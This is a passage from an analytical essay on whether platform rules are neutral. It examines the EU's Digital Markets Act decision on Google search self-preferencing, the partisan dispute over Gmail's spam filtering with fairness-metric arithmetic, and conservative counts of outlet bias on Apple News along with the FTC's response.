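### How the Commission established favorable treatment

The Commission applied a three-part test, which PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services in EU search* describes in detail. The test is met if Google offers a service distinct from its search engine and shows it in or beside the search results, other companies offer similar services that also appear there, and Google treats its own service more favorably.

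A box of results counts as a distinct service if people can use it for more than searching the web, such as comparing hotel offers by price and starting a booking, or playing solitaire. A box can also qualify because of where its content comes from. Google fills its sports box mostly with data licensed from selected suppliers, so the Commission did not regard the box as the product of a web search.

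To decide whether treatment was favorable, the Commission compared services' prominence, including how often they appeared, how much information they showed, whether they had pictures or a special box, and what users could do with them. Google's shopping box, for example, led to a page with prices, ratings and shipping costs and to a products tab at the top of the results. No individual rival had its own tab. The Commission also objected when Google, without justification, required rivals to become its business partners to get the same prominence, because this turned them into suppliers to Google's service.

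Google's main defense was that all of this is search. The law defines search results as information in any format, and Google argued that a search engine may therefore give direct answers, use licensed data and help people buy things. It also argued that a separate service exists only if people use it for a different purpose, which would require evidence about users. The Commission accepted that results can take any format, but judged a service's purpose by its functions rather than by surveys.

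Google also said that services are similar only if users see them as alternatives, and that the Commission had shown no harm to rivals, suppliers or users. The Commission rejected both arguments, holding that similar functions are enough and that the law does not require proof of harm. This makes the rule much easier to enforce than the competition law behind the 2017 fine. It also means the decision is not evidence that consumers got worse results.

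The decision leaves out AI Overviews and AI Mode. In its press release *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), which also covers a separate fine over Google's app store, the European Commission said that Google had proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to the two features and that talks would continue. It did not explain there why it had left the features for later. Timing may be part of the reason, because the Commission sent Google its preliminary findings in March 2025, about a week before AI Overviews began to appear in EU countries.

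The law is also unsettled on whether AI summaries are part of a search engine. PPC Land mentions a Frankfurt court ruling that left the question open. Under the Commission's reasoning, a summary of pages from across the web looks like search, but one that draws on licensed data or lets people compare and book hotels looks more like a separate service.

### What Google changed

The Commission gave Google 60 days to comply and let the company choose how. Google could give similar services the same prominence as its own or remove the extra prominence it gave its own. Either would be equal treatment, though users might find one much more useful than the other. In the CER's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), rail, airline and hospitality groups welcomed the decision but said the practical details of compliance had not been settled.

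Google introduced a new search layout in Europe on September 8. Foo reported in *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results* that one specialized search engine appears at the top, followed by two more with fewer details. Below them is a row of hotels, airlines or restaurants without features such as live prices. Google's algorithm still determines the order. Google called the change the largest drop in quality in its history and said it helps companies like Booking.com at the expense of local businesses.

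The Next Web's *Google made search worse in Europe, and said so out loud* (2026) points out that the evidence for the drop in quality comes entirely from Google, which both designed the layout and judged it. But the article takes the complaint about local businesses seriously. A small hotel in Porto may now have to pay commission to a booking site to reach a customer who was already looking for it. As with Phillips-Brown's newspaper, it matters which parties the rule is neutral between, because a rule that treats Google and booking sites equally can still treat booking sites and hotels unequally.

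The 60 days ran out around September 21. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Google Self-Preferencing* that a campaign group compared searches for things to do in Brussels and found Google's own travel ads at the top on September 26, as in August 2024. The comparison covers only one query and doesn't establish that the ads break the order. Google went to court that month over a different order, about sharing search data with rivals (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026).

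### Testing for an excluded factor

An auditor can test a rule that excludes a factor by changing only that factor and checking whether the ranking changes. To find out whether advertisers get better positions on Google, for example, an auditor with access to its systems could save the rankings for a sample of real queries, switch one page's label from "advertiser" to "non-advertiser" and run the ranking again. If the page moves while everything else is held fixed, the label affects its rank. The auditor should change one page at a time, because relabeling every page would add or remove the same bonus everywhere and might leave the order unchanged.

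This test can miss a violation if the system uses a proxy. If Google ranked sites higher for having installed a certain measurement tool, and almost all sites with the tool were advertisers, switching a site's advertiser label would not change its rank, but advertisers would still rank higher. The auditor would need to vary the tool as well and ask whether it has any connection to relevance. Google asked the CMA for assurance that it would not have to publish the proxy signals behind its ranking scores, so the test probably depends on the regulator using its powers to get them.

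Outsiders can run a weaker version. Researchers could recruit 200 similar websites that don't advertise, pick half at random to buy Google ads for two months, and compare how the two groups' unpaid rankings change. But ads bring visitors, and some of those visitors may link to the site or return to it, which could raise the advertisers' rankings even if Google never looks at who buys ads.

Testing AI answers takes many more trials because the same query can produce different answers. Suppose an AI summary cites a publisher in 30% of answers. By a standard calculation, an auditor would need about 1,250 independent answers under each label to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 25% when the publisher's label changes. The auditor would also have to check how prominently the summary cites the publisher and how much of the publisher's content it uses. An auditor can't test the effect of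 opting out of AI Overviews within AI Overviews, because the publisher's content is no longer available there. But the auditor could test whether opting out of a Google service outside search affects how often AI Overviews cite the publisher.

Ownership is harder for an auditor to vary on its own than an advertising label, because Google's hotel box also differs from a link to Booking.com in its data, design and functions. The Commission's approach avoids this problem by comparing the prominence of the two services directly, without having to show that ownership caused the difference. But somebody then has to decide which services are similar and how to compare, for example, a large box halfway down the page with a small link at the top.

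Neither method can show that a search engine is neutral between viewpoints. Google would pass a test of all four British factors even if it demoted every page that argued for rent control, as long as it did so whether or not the publisher advertised. Regulators could add viewpoint to the list, but it would be much harder to test. An auditor can change an advertising label without touching the page, but can change the page's viewpoint only by rewriting it, which may also change how relevant, well argued or accurate it is.

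The tests would also miss errors that affect all publishers alike, such as AI summaries that misreport advertisers and non-advertisers equally often. On June 3, 2026, the CMA imposed a separate British rule that requires Google to take reasonable steps to attribute publishers' content clearly and accurately. That rule concerns who gets credit for a claim, and a summary can credit the right newspaper for a false claim.

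## Gmail's spam filter and unequal results from one rule

Republicans have complained for years that Gmail sends far more of their email to the spam folder than Democrats' email, and many believe Google intends it. Google answers that it applies the same filter to every sender. Procedural neutrality doesn't guarantee outcome neutrality, so a filter that ignores political affiliation can still send far more of one party's email to spam.

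### The study of the 2020 campaign

The main evidence of unequal results comes from *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022), a study by computer scientists at North Carolina State University. They opened 102 email accounts, 34 each on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and signed them up for email from both presidential candidates, 78 Senate candidates and 156 House candidates. The accounts received 318,108 messages between July 1 and November 30, 2020.

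The researchers left 22 accounts on each service untouched. In those accounts, Gmail sent 67.6% of Republican emails to spam but 8.2% of Democratic ones. Outlook flagged 95.8% of Democratic emails and 75.4% of Republican ones. Yahoo also flagged Democratic emails more often, by 14.2 percentage points.

The parties might have written different kinds of email, so the researchers paired Republican messages with similar Democratic ones. One comparison matched messages by features such as length, capital letters and the number of links and images. Six others matched them by the vocabulary of topics such as fundraising and political issues. Gmail's gap shrank in some comparisons but stayed above 40 points. It shrank partly because Gmail had flagged almost every Republican message about the "radical left", and Democrats sent few messages on that subject.

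Matching could not account for the sender's reputation, including how many other people had reported its messages. Google (2022) made this objection in its reply to a Republican complaint and added that the study had ignored internet addresses, domains and whether senders had authenticated their mail. These are serious gaps. Google's lawyers also argued that 34 accounts were too few to represent 1.5 billion users, but this is less convincing because results barely varied among the 22 untouched Gmail accounts. A better objection is that few people subscribe to more than 200 campaigns and never open a message.

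The researchers used the other 12 accounts on each service to test whether users could change the results. Opening every message in four of them made little difference. In another four, the researchers moved everything in the inbox to spam every five days. Gmail then flagged 54.2% of Democratic and 83.9% of Republican emails, a gap of about 30 percentage points, compared with about 59 in the untouched accounts. In the last four, they moved everything from spam to the inbox, and Gmail's rates fell to zero for Democrats and 5.3% for Republicans. Neither action changed Outlook's results much. Yahoo's gap nearly disappeared when the researchers moved inbox messages to spam, but grew slightly when they moved spam to the inbox.

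A Gmail user who wants Republican email could therefore get nearly all of it by moving messages out of spam. WinRed, a fundraising platform that serves Republicans, disputes this, saying that party staffers repeatedly moved their candidates' emails to the inbox without effect. WinRed has an interest in the dispute, and the experiment is better evidence. But Iqbal and colleagues note that people seldom open their spam folders, and an undecided voter is unlikely to look for campaign mail there.

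### The complaint and the lawsuit

In April 2022 three Republican committees complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign finance law, that Gmail's filter amounted to an illegal corporate contribution to Joe Biden and other Democrats. A contribution must be intended to influence an election, and the FEC concluded in *MUR 7991* (2023) that Google filtered spam for commercial reasons. Even if the study proved that the filter hurt Republicans more, that would not establish an electoral purpose. The FEC voted 6–0 to dismiss the complaint, but remarked that Google had not explained in any detail why the parties' results differed.

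The Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google in October 2022 over a different pattern. It said that since December 2021 Gmail had sent nearly all the RNC's emails to spam at the end of each month, when they usually raise the most money. Google suggested several causes, including user reports that build up over the month, but the RNC's contractors said they had seen no rise in reports. The RNC sent two groups of users the same message with links to different versions of its donation page. Emails linking to one version reached inboxes at the normal rate, while almost all of those linking to the other went to spam. The RNC conceded that this suggested Gmail was not filtering by the messages' content. The sender was the same for both groups, so the test suggests that something about the link made the difference.

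Judge Daniel Calabretta of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed *Republican National Committee v. Google* in 2023, though he called the case close. Section 230, a US law, protects online services that block objectionable material in good faith, and he found the claim of political hostility speculative. He accepted the North Carolina study as some evidence of bad faith. But the researchers had written that they had "no reason to believe" the bias was deliberate, the other two services leaned the opposite way, and Gmail responded quickly to what users did, which made user behavior a more plausible cause.

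The RNC came back with new allegations that the diversions had stopped once it sued, even though it was sending more email before the November election, and that Google's own data had put the RNC's rate of spam reports within the suggested limits. According to Goldman's *Court Blows Up Gmail's Section 230 Protection*, Calabretta ruled in July 2024 that the timing and the lack of a clear explanation for the monthly diversions made bad faith plausible enough to defeat Google's immunity at that stage. He dismissed the case anyway, because the RNC could not show that such conduct would break California law. The state's civil rights statute does not cover political affiliation, and he declined to treat email providers like carriers that must deliver everything.

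In *Republican National Committee v. Google* (2026), the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal of the RNC's lawsuit, largely because the RNC was not a Gmail user and had no relationship with Google that gave it a claim. When deciding whether to dismiss a case, judges assume the alleged facts are true and ask whether they would break the law, so no court has decided whether Google discriminated against the RNC.

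### The FTC letter and the evidence of intent

In August 2025 the dispute reached the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned Google's parent company in *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail* (2025) that partisan filtering might be an unfair or deceptive practice. He wrote that consumers expect to hear from candidates they have chosen, and that a filter that prevents this may harm them. Google replied that its filters "apply equally" regardless of ideology, according to TechRadar's *The FTC thinks Gmail is discriminating with "partisan" spam filters*.

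Ferguson relied on press reports about Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. According to Townhall, a conservative site, the firm sent emails that were identical except for their donation link. The email with a WinRed link went to spam with a warning, while the one with a link to ActBlue, the Democrats' equivalent, reached the inbox. An auditor would use a similar test for an excluded factor, and the result is good evidence that the link mattered. But the links differ in reputation as well as party, so the test can't show whether Gmail responded to reputation or to party.

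There is evidence that WinRed had earned a bad reputation. The security journalist Krebs (2025) interviewed two companies that run spamtraps, which are email addresses set up to catch unsolicited mail. Nobody uses them to sign up for anything, so a sender that keeps hitting them has probably bought or harvested addresses. Both companies found that WinRed's emails hit their traps much more often than ActBlue's. Unlike user reports, trap hits don't depend on what anyone thinks of Republicans. However, many of one company's traps are on old domains that once had real owners, so a campaign with an outdated list might hit some of them without having bought any addresses.

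The second company, SURBL, also publishes a blocklist of suspicious domains. Its chief executive told Krebs that content plays no part in its decisions. WinRed says Google relied on SURBL and another outside service, Spamhaus, and that such services had labeled Republican content "pro-Trump political warmongering". If a blocklist did penalize political content, viewpoint could influence Gmail's results even though Google's own rules ignored it, so an audit for excluded factors would also have to cover a company's suppliers.

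*Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (Barrabi, 2026) reports that Google stopped using a blocklist on September 15, 2025. It also describes a study by Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell, who estimated that Republicans lost 142,126 first-time donations to spam filters during two periods of 2025. In the first period, which affected only Outlook, first-time donations through WinRed fell 83% below normal. In the second, they fell 75% across Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. The estimate does not show whether the filtering was justified or deliberate. The way WinRed sent email, or a shared blocklist, would also more easily explain simultaneous trouble at three competing companies than a political decision at Google would.

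The best evidence of intent is still the timing of the RNC's recovery in October 2022. A technical change or a drop in user reports could have produced the same pattern, and only Google's internal records could show which explanation is right. Ferguson also cited a leaked video of company executives upset by Donald Trump's 2016 victory, but it shows their opinions and is little evidence of how the filter works. The Washington Examiner's *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations. They call it spam* argues that even if the filtering is legitimate, a few companies have too much unaccountable power over political communication. That complaint doesn't require proof of intent.

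### Three ways to measure equal results

Iqbal and colleagues compared how often each service flagged each party's email as spam. A filter has equal flagging rates if it sends the same share of both parties' messages to spam, whether or not recipients wanted them.

Two other measures account for this. A filter has equal error rates if it misses the same share of each party's unwanted messages and wrongly flags the same share of each party's wanted ones. It has equal precision if the same share of each party's flagged messages is unwanted. Someone who wants to hear from a party will care most about how often the filter wrongly flags its messages, while precision matters more to someone deciding whether it is safe to ignore the spam folder.

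Suppose two parties each send 2,000 messages. Recipients don't want 800 of Party A's messages (a base rate of 40%) and 400 of Party B's (20%). The filter catches 75% of unwanted messages from each party, and 80% of what it flags is unwanted.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted messages | 800 of 2,000 (40%) | 400 of 2,000 (20%) |
| Unwanted messages flagged | 600 of 800 (75%) | 300 of 400 (75%) |
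| Wanted messages flagged | 150 of 1,200 (12.5%) | 75 of 1,600 (4.7%) |
| All messages flagged | 750 of 2,000 (37.5%) | 375 of 2,000 (18.8%) |
| Precision | 600 of 750 (80%) | 300 of 375 (80%) |

The filter has the same precision for both parties and catches the same share of unwanted mail from each. But it flags twice as many of Party A's messages, and wanted email from Party A is more than two and a half times as likely to go to spam as wanted email from the other party.

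This follows from arithmetic. Let *p* be the base rate, *c* the share of unwanted messages the filter catches and *q* its precision. Out of *N* messages, the filter catches *cpN* unwanted ones. Since these make up a share *q* of everything it flags, it must also flag *cpN*(1 − *q*)/*q* wanted ones. There are (1 − *p*)*N* wanted messages in all, so:

share of wanted messages flagged = *c* × (1 − *q*)/*q* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

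The first two terms are the same for both parties and multiply to 0.1875. The last term is 2/3 for Party A and 1/4 for Party B, so the filter flags 12.5% of Party A's wanted mail and 4.7% of Party B's. If the base rates differ and the filter flags some wanted mail along with the unwanted, a filter with equal catch rates and equal precision for both parties must flag a larger share of one party's wanted mail.

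Correcting one inequality creates another. If the filter also flagged 12.5% of Party B's wanted messages, or 200 messages, its precision for Party B would fall to 60%. Flagging 750 messages from each party would equalize the flagging rates, but at least 350 of Party B's flagged messages would be wanted, because only 400 of its messages are unwanted. Flagging 375 from each party would also equalize the rates, but it would leave at least 425 of Party A's unwanted messages in people's inboxes.

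Researchers worked out this conflict in a debate about software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that several fairness criteria cannot all hold when reoffending rates differ between groups. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg and colleagues, 2016) proved a similar result for systems that give each case a score instead of a yes or no.

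Their result also applies to a filter that estimates the probability that each message is unwanted. The filter is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the messages it scores at 70% are unwanted, whichever party sent them. The average score of a party's messages must then equal its base rate. Suppose also that the average score is *x* for both parties' unwanted messages and *y* for both parties' wanted messages. In the example, 0.4*x* + 0.6*y* = 0.4 for Party A and 0.2*x* + 0.8*y* = 0.2 for Party B. The only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which means the filter never makes a mistake.

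Calibration alone is also a weak safeguard. The survey *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) explains that a company can manipulate a score and keep it calibrated by ignoring relevant information. If 40% of Party A's messages and 20% of Party B's are spam, a filter could score every Party A message at 40% and every Party B message at 20% without looking at any of them, and the scores would be calibrated. But if the filter flags everything above 30%, it sends all of Party A's email to spam and none of Party B's.

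### What base rates could explain about Gmail

A difference in flagging rates alone therefore doesn't show that a filter treats one party's mail less accurately. But if a filter has the same catch rate and precision for both parties, its flagging rates are proportional to their base rates. Gmail flagged Republican emails about eight times as often as Democratic ones, so a difference in base rates would explain its results only if Republican emails were also unwanted about eight times as often.

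This explanation is harder to accept because Outlook and Yahoo flagged Democratic emails more often than Republican ones, and the same pair of base rates can't explain opposite results. Either the services' users wanted very different mail, or at least one filter was more accurate for one party than for the other.

Gmail's error rates also depend on which messages count as wanted. The researchers subscribed to every campaign. If subscribing means wanting every later message, then every flagged message was an error, and the error rates would be 67.6% for Republicans and 8.2% for Democrats. Calabretta rejected a similar argument from the RNC, reasoning that people who sign up once don't necessarily want each later message. The study can't show which messages were wanted, because nobody was reading the mail in the test accounts.

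### User reports as a baseline

Google lets its users define spam. Iqbal and colleagues point out that Google's definition covers anything the user doesn't want, whereas academic definitions usually require a message to be unsolicited or sent indiscriminately. Google told the FEC that user feedback is "key" to its filter.

This baseline seems right for a person's own mailbox. The filter's aim is to deliver the mail its user wants, so in Phillips-Brown's terms the user's political tastes are internal to that aim. If a Democrat reports an RNC email as spam because she dislikes the party, Gmail should stop showing her such emails.

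It is harder to justify using her report to sort a Republican's mail. Iqbal and colleagues suggest that the filters may have done this by applying what they learned from some voters' reports to other voters' mail. That possibility also weakens a later Republican study by Inbox.GOP, whose test accounts opened and clicked on all content equally. Townhall (2026) argued that the study seemed to refute Google's claim of equal treatment, but reports from millions of other users could still have affected how the test accounts' mail was filtered.

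People may report political email as spam because they disagree with it. One reader of Krebs's article promised to flag every Republican message, and another wondered whether people could sign up for a campaign they disliked to report its email. These comments show that partisan reporting is possible, but they aren't evidence that it is common. Google's lawyers listed more ordinary reasons, such as forgetting about a subscription, getting too many messages or clearing out a crowded inbox, and a click on the spam button doesn't record which reason applied.

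User feedback also misses some of the filter's mistakes. People see unwanted messages in their inbox and can report them, but they rarely find wanted messages in the spam folder. Google will therefore tend to underestimate how often the filter wrongly marks email as spam, especially for a party whose messages mostly go to spam.

Google could measure these errors by delivering a small random sample of flagged campaign emails to the inbox, after checking them for malware, and asking recipients whether they wanted them. With a similar sample of unflagged messages, it could estimate error rates and precision for each party. To look for partisan reporting, it could compare spam reports from people who had opened a campaign's emails or donated through them with reports from everyone else. If Republican emails drew more reports only from people who had never shown interest in them, Google would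 have a reason to give those reports less weight when filtering other people's mail.

### A separate rule for campaigns

Google has twice changed its rules for political senders in response to the dispute. Word to the Wise's *Gmail Program for Election Mail* (2022) reports that Google asked the FEC in 2022 whether it could run a pilot that relied mainly on recipients' direct feedback instead of its standard spam detection. Google proposed to ask users whether they wanted to keep hearing from a sender, and offered the program to both parties on the same terms. The FEC approved the pilot, which ran from September 13, 2022 to January 31, 2023, according to Google's *Gmail Verified Sender Program Pilot technical implementation*. Google said the RNC never signed up.

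Google's new program for political campaigns began on September 8, 2026. Greenwood (2026), in *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*, reports that campaigns must register with election authorities, pass identity checks and keep their spam rate below 0.3% over 14 days. Google defines the spam rate as the share of a sender's messages that recipients manually mark as spam. But CaptainDNS's *Gmail verifies the sender, not the desire to receive those emails* points out that verified campaigns are not guaranteed to reach the inbox. A campaign that reaches the limit on its spam rate risks a seven-day suspension or permanent removal.

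In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026), Democratic strategist Kenneth Pennington calls the program a "VIP lane for campaigns". Google told the FEC in 2022 that its spam policies applied to all bulk senders, political or not, and that it didn't exempt even its own products. It is now giving up some of that neutrality between senders to try to be neutral between parties. The program offers both parties the same terms but treats political senders differently from charities and shops.

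The 0.3% limit also leaves campaigns vulnerable to partisan reporting. If a campaign sends one message to 100,000 Gmail users and 200 of them report it as spam, its rate is 0.2%. About a hundred more reports, from opponents who signed up to make them, would bring it to the limit. If the campaign had a smaller list, fewer opponents could do the same.

Amanda Elliott, a Republican strategist quoted in the same article, expects the program to help show whether Republican emails go to spam because of the party or because of poor email practices. It could do so in part. If verified Republican campaigns follow the same practices as Democratic ones and their emails still land in spam more often, poor practices will be a less likely explanation, but it will remain possible that users are reporting the emails as spam for partisan reasons.

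## Apple News and the counting of outlets

Apple News comes installed on every iPhone, and human editors choose its most prominent stories. Its readers haven't signed up for particular outlets the way Gmail users sign up for a campaign's email. Without a list of what readers wanted, critics can't measure the editors' mistakes, so they have counted outlets instead.

In January 2026 the Media Research Center (MRC), a conservative watchdog group, recorded the top 20 stories on Apple News every morning. Fox Business' *Apple News boosts left-leaning news outlets, shuts out conservative sources* reports that 440 of the 620 stories (71%) came from left-leaning outlets and none from right-leaning ones. The Washington Post had 72 stories, the Wall Street Journal and the Associated Press had 54 each, and Fox News and the New York Post had none. MRC took its labels from AllSides, a company that rates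 the political slant of news outlets.

The other 180 stories may not all be centrist, though people often describe them that way. The 620 include 30 stories from The Athletic, a sports site that AllSides had not rated the previous October, and 27 items that Apple made itself, mostly links to its podcast. Without these 57 items, the left-leaning share would be between 68% and 78%, depending on how MRC had classed them, and the right-leaning share would still be zero. A White House page reported the figures differently, attributing all 620 stories to left-leaning organizations.

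### A theory of deception

On February 11, 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who had earlier written to Google about Gmail, sent a letter to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook. He wrote that the agency "is not the speech police" and could not require Apple to balance its news, but he argued that Apple might be misleading its customers.

According to the passage the FTC published, a company that promotes or suppresses articles because of their viewpoint may break the law if the practice contradicts its own terms of service, if it defies consumers' reasonable expectations so that failing to disclose it is a material omission, or if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. MRC Free Speech America (2026) recounts that Ferguson urged Cook to review Apple's terms and correct any curation that conflicted with them.

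The argument from the terms of service looks weak, because Gilman (2026), in *Speech, Section 5, and Some Curious Scribbling*, found nothing in them that promised political neutrality, balance or even accuracy. The argument from expectations has more support. CJR's *The Business of Balance* (2025) cites research in which more than half of Americans said they preferred news with no particular point of view. CJR elsewhere reports a 2022 Pew poll in which 76% of US adults, but only 44% of journalists, said journalists should always strive to give every side equal coverage. But the poll asked what journalists should do. A reader can want equal coverage without believing that Apple provides it, and the FTC would need evidence of that belief.

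Readers can get news elsewhere, which may limit any harm, but MRC's president, David Bozell, argues that the app's privileged place on the iPhone makes it hard to avoid. In a letter described by Fox News, he told the FTC that Apple devices often override users' attempts to stop giving Apple News preference, and suggested that this might violate competition law.

Even if Ferguson's theory succeeded, it would not require Apple to be neutral. Apple could probably comply while choosing the same stories, as long as it stated clearly that its editors use their own judgment and do not aim for political balance.

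MRC later made two narrower accusations that are easier to test, because checking them doesn't require deciding which outlets are left-leaning. After the January count, Apple said users could "follow or block specific publications or topics", but MRC found that stories from blocked outlets still appeared when Apple's editors had selected them. Apple discloses this on a support page, so the dispute is about whether the shorter statement misleads people. *‘Deceptive Trade’?* (2026), an article on MRC's site NewsBusters, reports that MRC also applied to have its own publications included and that Apple said it no longer accepted unsolicited applications, although Apple's website encouraged publishers to apply.

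### Why US law treats curation as expression

Ferguson had a good reason not to demand balance directly. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social media companies could moderate posts. The Texas law forbade them to remove or demote posts based on viewpoint. The Court sent both cases back without finally deciding whether the laws were valid, because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion explained how the First Amendment applies to a curated feed.

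The opinion starts from *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), in which the Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticized. An editor who decides what to include is expressing something, even when other people wrote the articles. Kagan reasoned that a platform does the same when it selects and orders other people's posts by its own standards, and that it keeps its First Amendment protection even if it leaves out only a few. The government therefore can't make the platform change the mix merely because officials think a different balance of views would be better. In a line that Gilman quotes, the Court warned against letting the government pursue "its own conception of speech nirvana".

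Apple's editors pick a few stories a day from thousands, so their work resembles a newspaper's more than Facebook's does. A law requiring equal numbers of stories from the left and the right would be very unlikely to survive a First Amendment challenge, but a ban on false advertising could, because the First Amendment doesn't protect fraud. Gilman accepts that the FTC might have a case if Apple's practices departed sharply from specific claims in its marketing, but he thinks this is unlikely and sees no such claims in Ferguson's letter.

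The law is less clear for automated curation. Kagan's opinion left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to users' behavior. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company that hands moderation to an AI model has still made an expressive choice. A front page that editors assemble therefore has firmer protection than one that a language model assembles with little human direction.

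Critics also objected to the letter itself. Alex Abdo of Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute said the letter seemed to be part of a campaign of "jawboning", in which officials use informal pressure to get what they can't lawfully order (Oremus, 2026, *Trump's campaign against 'left-wing' media finds a new target*). Bozell replied that the FTC has every right to examine a dominant platform when there is credible evidence of discrimination. Both could be right in principle. An agency may investigate false statements, but a vague warning can push a company to change its coverage even if the agency has no case.

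### What Apple did

Apple did not publicly reply to the letter. In a statement about MRC's count, it said the app offers more than 3,000 publications, including Fox News, the New York Post and the Washington Examiner. MRC's complaint was about which stories Apple features, not whether the app carries conservative outlets.

Two days after the letter, a story from a right-leaning outlet appeared among the morning's top 20 for the first time in 100 days. NewsBusters' *Apple News After Viral MRC Study, Ups Right-Leaning Outlets Inclusion* (2026) counts eight such stories in February, seven of them from Fox News, out of 530 from rated outlets.

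The timing suggests that Apple reacted. As a precedent, Tani (2026) reports in *Apple News’ political honeymoon is over as MAGA ratchets up the pressure* that Apple let the Daily Mail into its British service after the newspaper complained to regulators about being blocked. Still, the change was small. In *60 to 1*, Moon (2026) reports that over MRC's first full year of counting, 81 of 6,849 Apple News stories from rated outlets (about 1%) were right-leaning and 4,832 (71%) were left-leaning. On Google News, 239 of 6,317 stories (about 4%) were right-leaning.

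Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, also wrote to Cook, asking for Apple's internal data on the political distribution of its stories and the findings of any audit for bias (Blackburn, 2026). *MRC President David Bozell Urges FTC Chairman to Investigate Apple News* (Cornelio, 2026) reports that Bozell asked the FTC in March to open an investigation and wrote again on November 30.

### Who decides which outlets lean left

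AllSides labels outlets using a panel drawn from the left, center and right, along with surveys in which ordinary Americans rate articles without knowing who published them. It weights the surveys to reflect the country's mix of political views. A "center" label therefore means roughly that the average American sees the outlet as being in the middle, not that the outlet is accurate. The same content could get a different label in another country.

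Ad Fontes Media (2025), another rating company, builds an outlet's score from the scores of individual articles. At least three analysts, one each from the left, center and right, score every article in its human-rated sample. According to CJR, the company has also trained an AI model on its analysts' reviews. Media Bias/Fact Check, a third rater, places outlets on a scale from very liberal to very conservative.

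MRC relies on AllSides but distrusts some other raters. Its *Apple & Google News Feature Outlets Favored by Ad Fontes, NewsGuard Ratings* (Moon, 2026) calls Ad Fontes "leftist", along with NewsGuard, which rates outlets' credibility.

AllSides did its own audit of Apple News in October 2025, before the dispute. *Apple News Bias Analysis, 2025* (Weinzierl and Mastrine, 2025) examined 166 articles from two sections that Apple's editors curate. Media Bias/Fact Check's undated *Apple News* reports on another 100 articles.

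| Count | Stories | Left | Center | Right | Unrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllSides ratings, October 2025 | 166 | 50% | 23% | 2% | 24% |
| AllSides ratings, MRC's full year | 6,849 | 71% | 28% | 1% | left out |
| Media Bias/Fact Check ratings | 100 | 68% | 20% | 12% | none listed |

Much of the gap between 50% and 71% comes from the unrated outlets. If the October audit had left them out too, its left-leaning share would have been about 66%. Media Bias/Fact Check found far more right-leaning stories, but its ratings, the date or the part of the app it sampled could explain that. Applying all three companies' ratings to the same stories would show how much the ratings matter.

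A few of the labels are disputable. Tani objects to labeling the Wall Street Journal centrist because its opinion pages lean right. AllSides rates the Journal's news and opinion separately, and the October audit used the news rating. If all 54 of the Journal's January stories had counted as right-leaning, the right's share would have risen from zero to 9%. If the 54 Associated Press stories had also moved from left to center, the left would still have had 386 stories, about seven times the right's 54. The imbalance is large under either set of labels, although the claim that Apple featured nothing from the right depends on how the Journal is labeled.

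Another objection is that Apple News is personalized, so MRC may have been studying its own feed. This doesn't apply to the two sections AllSides audited, where Apple's editors choose the stories and users can't change them by blocking outlets. In the main section, Top Stories, 54% of articles came from the left and none from the right. But AllSides found only about six articles a day in each section, and MRC recorded 20. Unless the layout had changed, some of MRC's stories came from elsewhere in the app, where personalization could have affected the selection. AppleInsider's *Right-wing think tank again wrongly wants Apple News punished for bias* (2026) blames MRC's methods for the whole result, which is hard to reconcile with the audit of Top Stories.

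### An outlet's label and an article's slant

Both MRC and AllSides label every article by its outlet. The articles counted as left-leaning in the October audit include a CNN report on the Nobel Prize in medicine, a CBS report on a hurricane, and a Politico story about racist messages among young Republican leaders. After Ferguson's letter, Fox News stories about colon cancer and a delayed NASA launch counted toward the right.

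An outlet's label describes its coverage on average, but Apple's editors don't choose articles at random. They could fill a feed with stories critical of Democrats from left-leaning newspapers, or with nonpolitical stories from conservative ones, and the labels would misdescribe the feed in both cases. Apple could even satisfy MRC's measure by featuring more of Fox's weather and health coverage, which would do little to make the feed neutral in viewpoint.

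The labels do carry some information, because an outlet's politics can affect which stories it covers and what it emphasizes. They are most useful when the subject is political. MRC found that all 57 headlines on immigration enforcement and its funding in the first half of February came from left-leaning or center outlets. On the Republican primaries in May, it counted 63% from left-leaning outlets and 13% from right-leaning ones (Moon, 2026, *Apple News Dishes on Trump, GOP Primaries*). The imbalance evidently varies by topic, which can't be seen in a yearly total.

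A better audit would take the political articles from a month of Top Stories, remove the outlets' names and ask a politically mixed panel to rate each one for slant. It could then compare these articles with others on the same events that Apple's editors did not choose. The panelists would sometimes disagree, but their ratings would measure the articles readers saw.

### Equal to what?

AllSides says its audit doesn't address whether Apple News ought to be more balanced. Yet on its chart of news aggregators, AllSides calls its own feed the "most balanced" because it takes 33% of its articles from the left, 33% from the center and 34% from the right, which makes equal thirds the baseline. The White House instead says aggregators should feature all kinds of news "proportionately", but doesn't specify in proportion to what.

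The possible baselines can give very different results. If right-leaning outlets make up 30% of an app's publications, attract 25% of its readers and publish 10% of its articles, their proportional share of a 20-story list is six places by number of outlets, five by readership and two by output. Each baseline also has a flaw. Counting outlets gives a small blog the same weight as a national newspaper, and counting articles rewards outlets that publish many short items. Readership partly reflects past promotion, including promotion by Apple.

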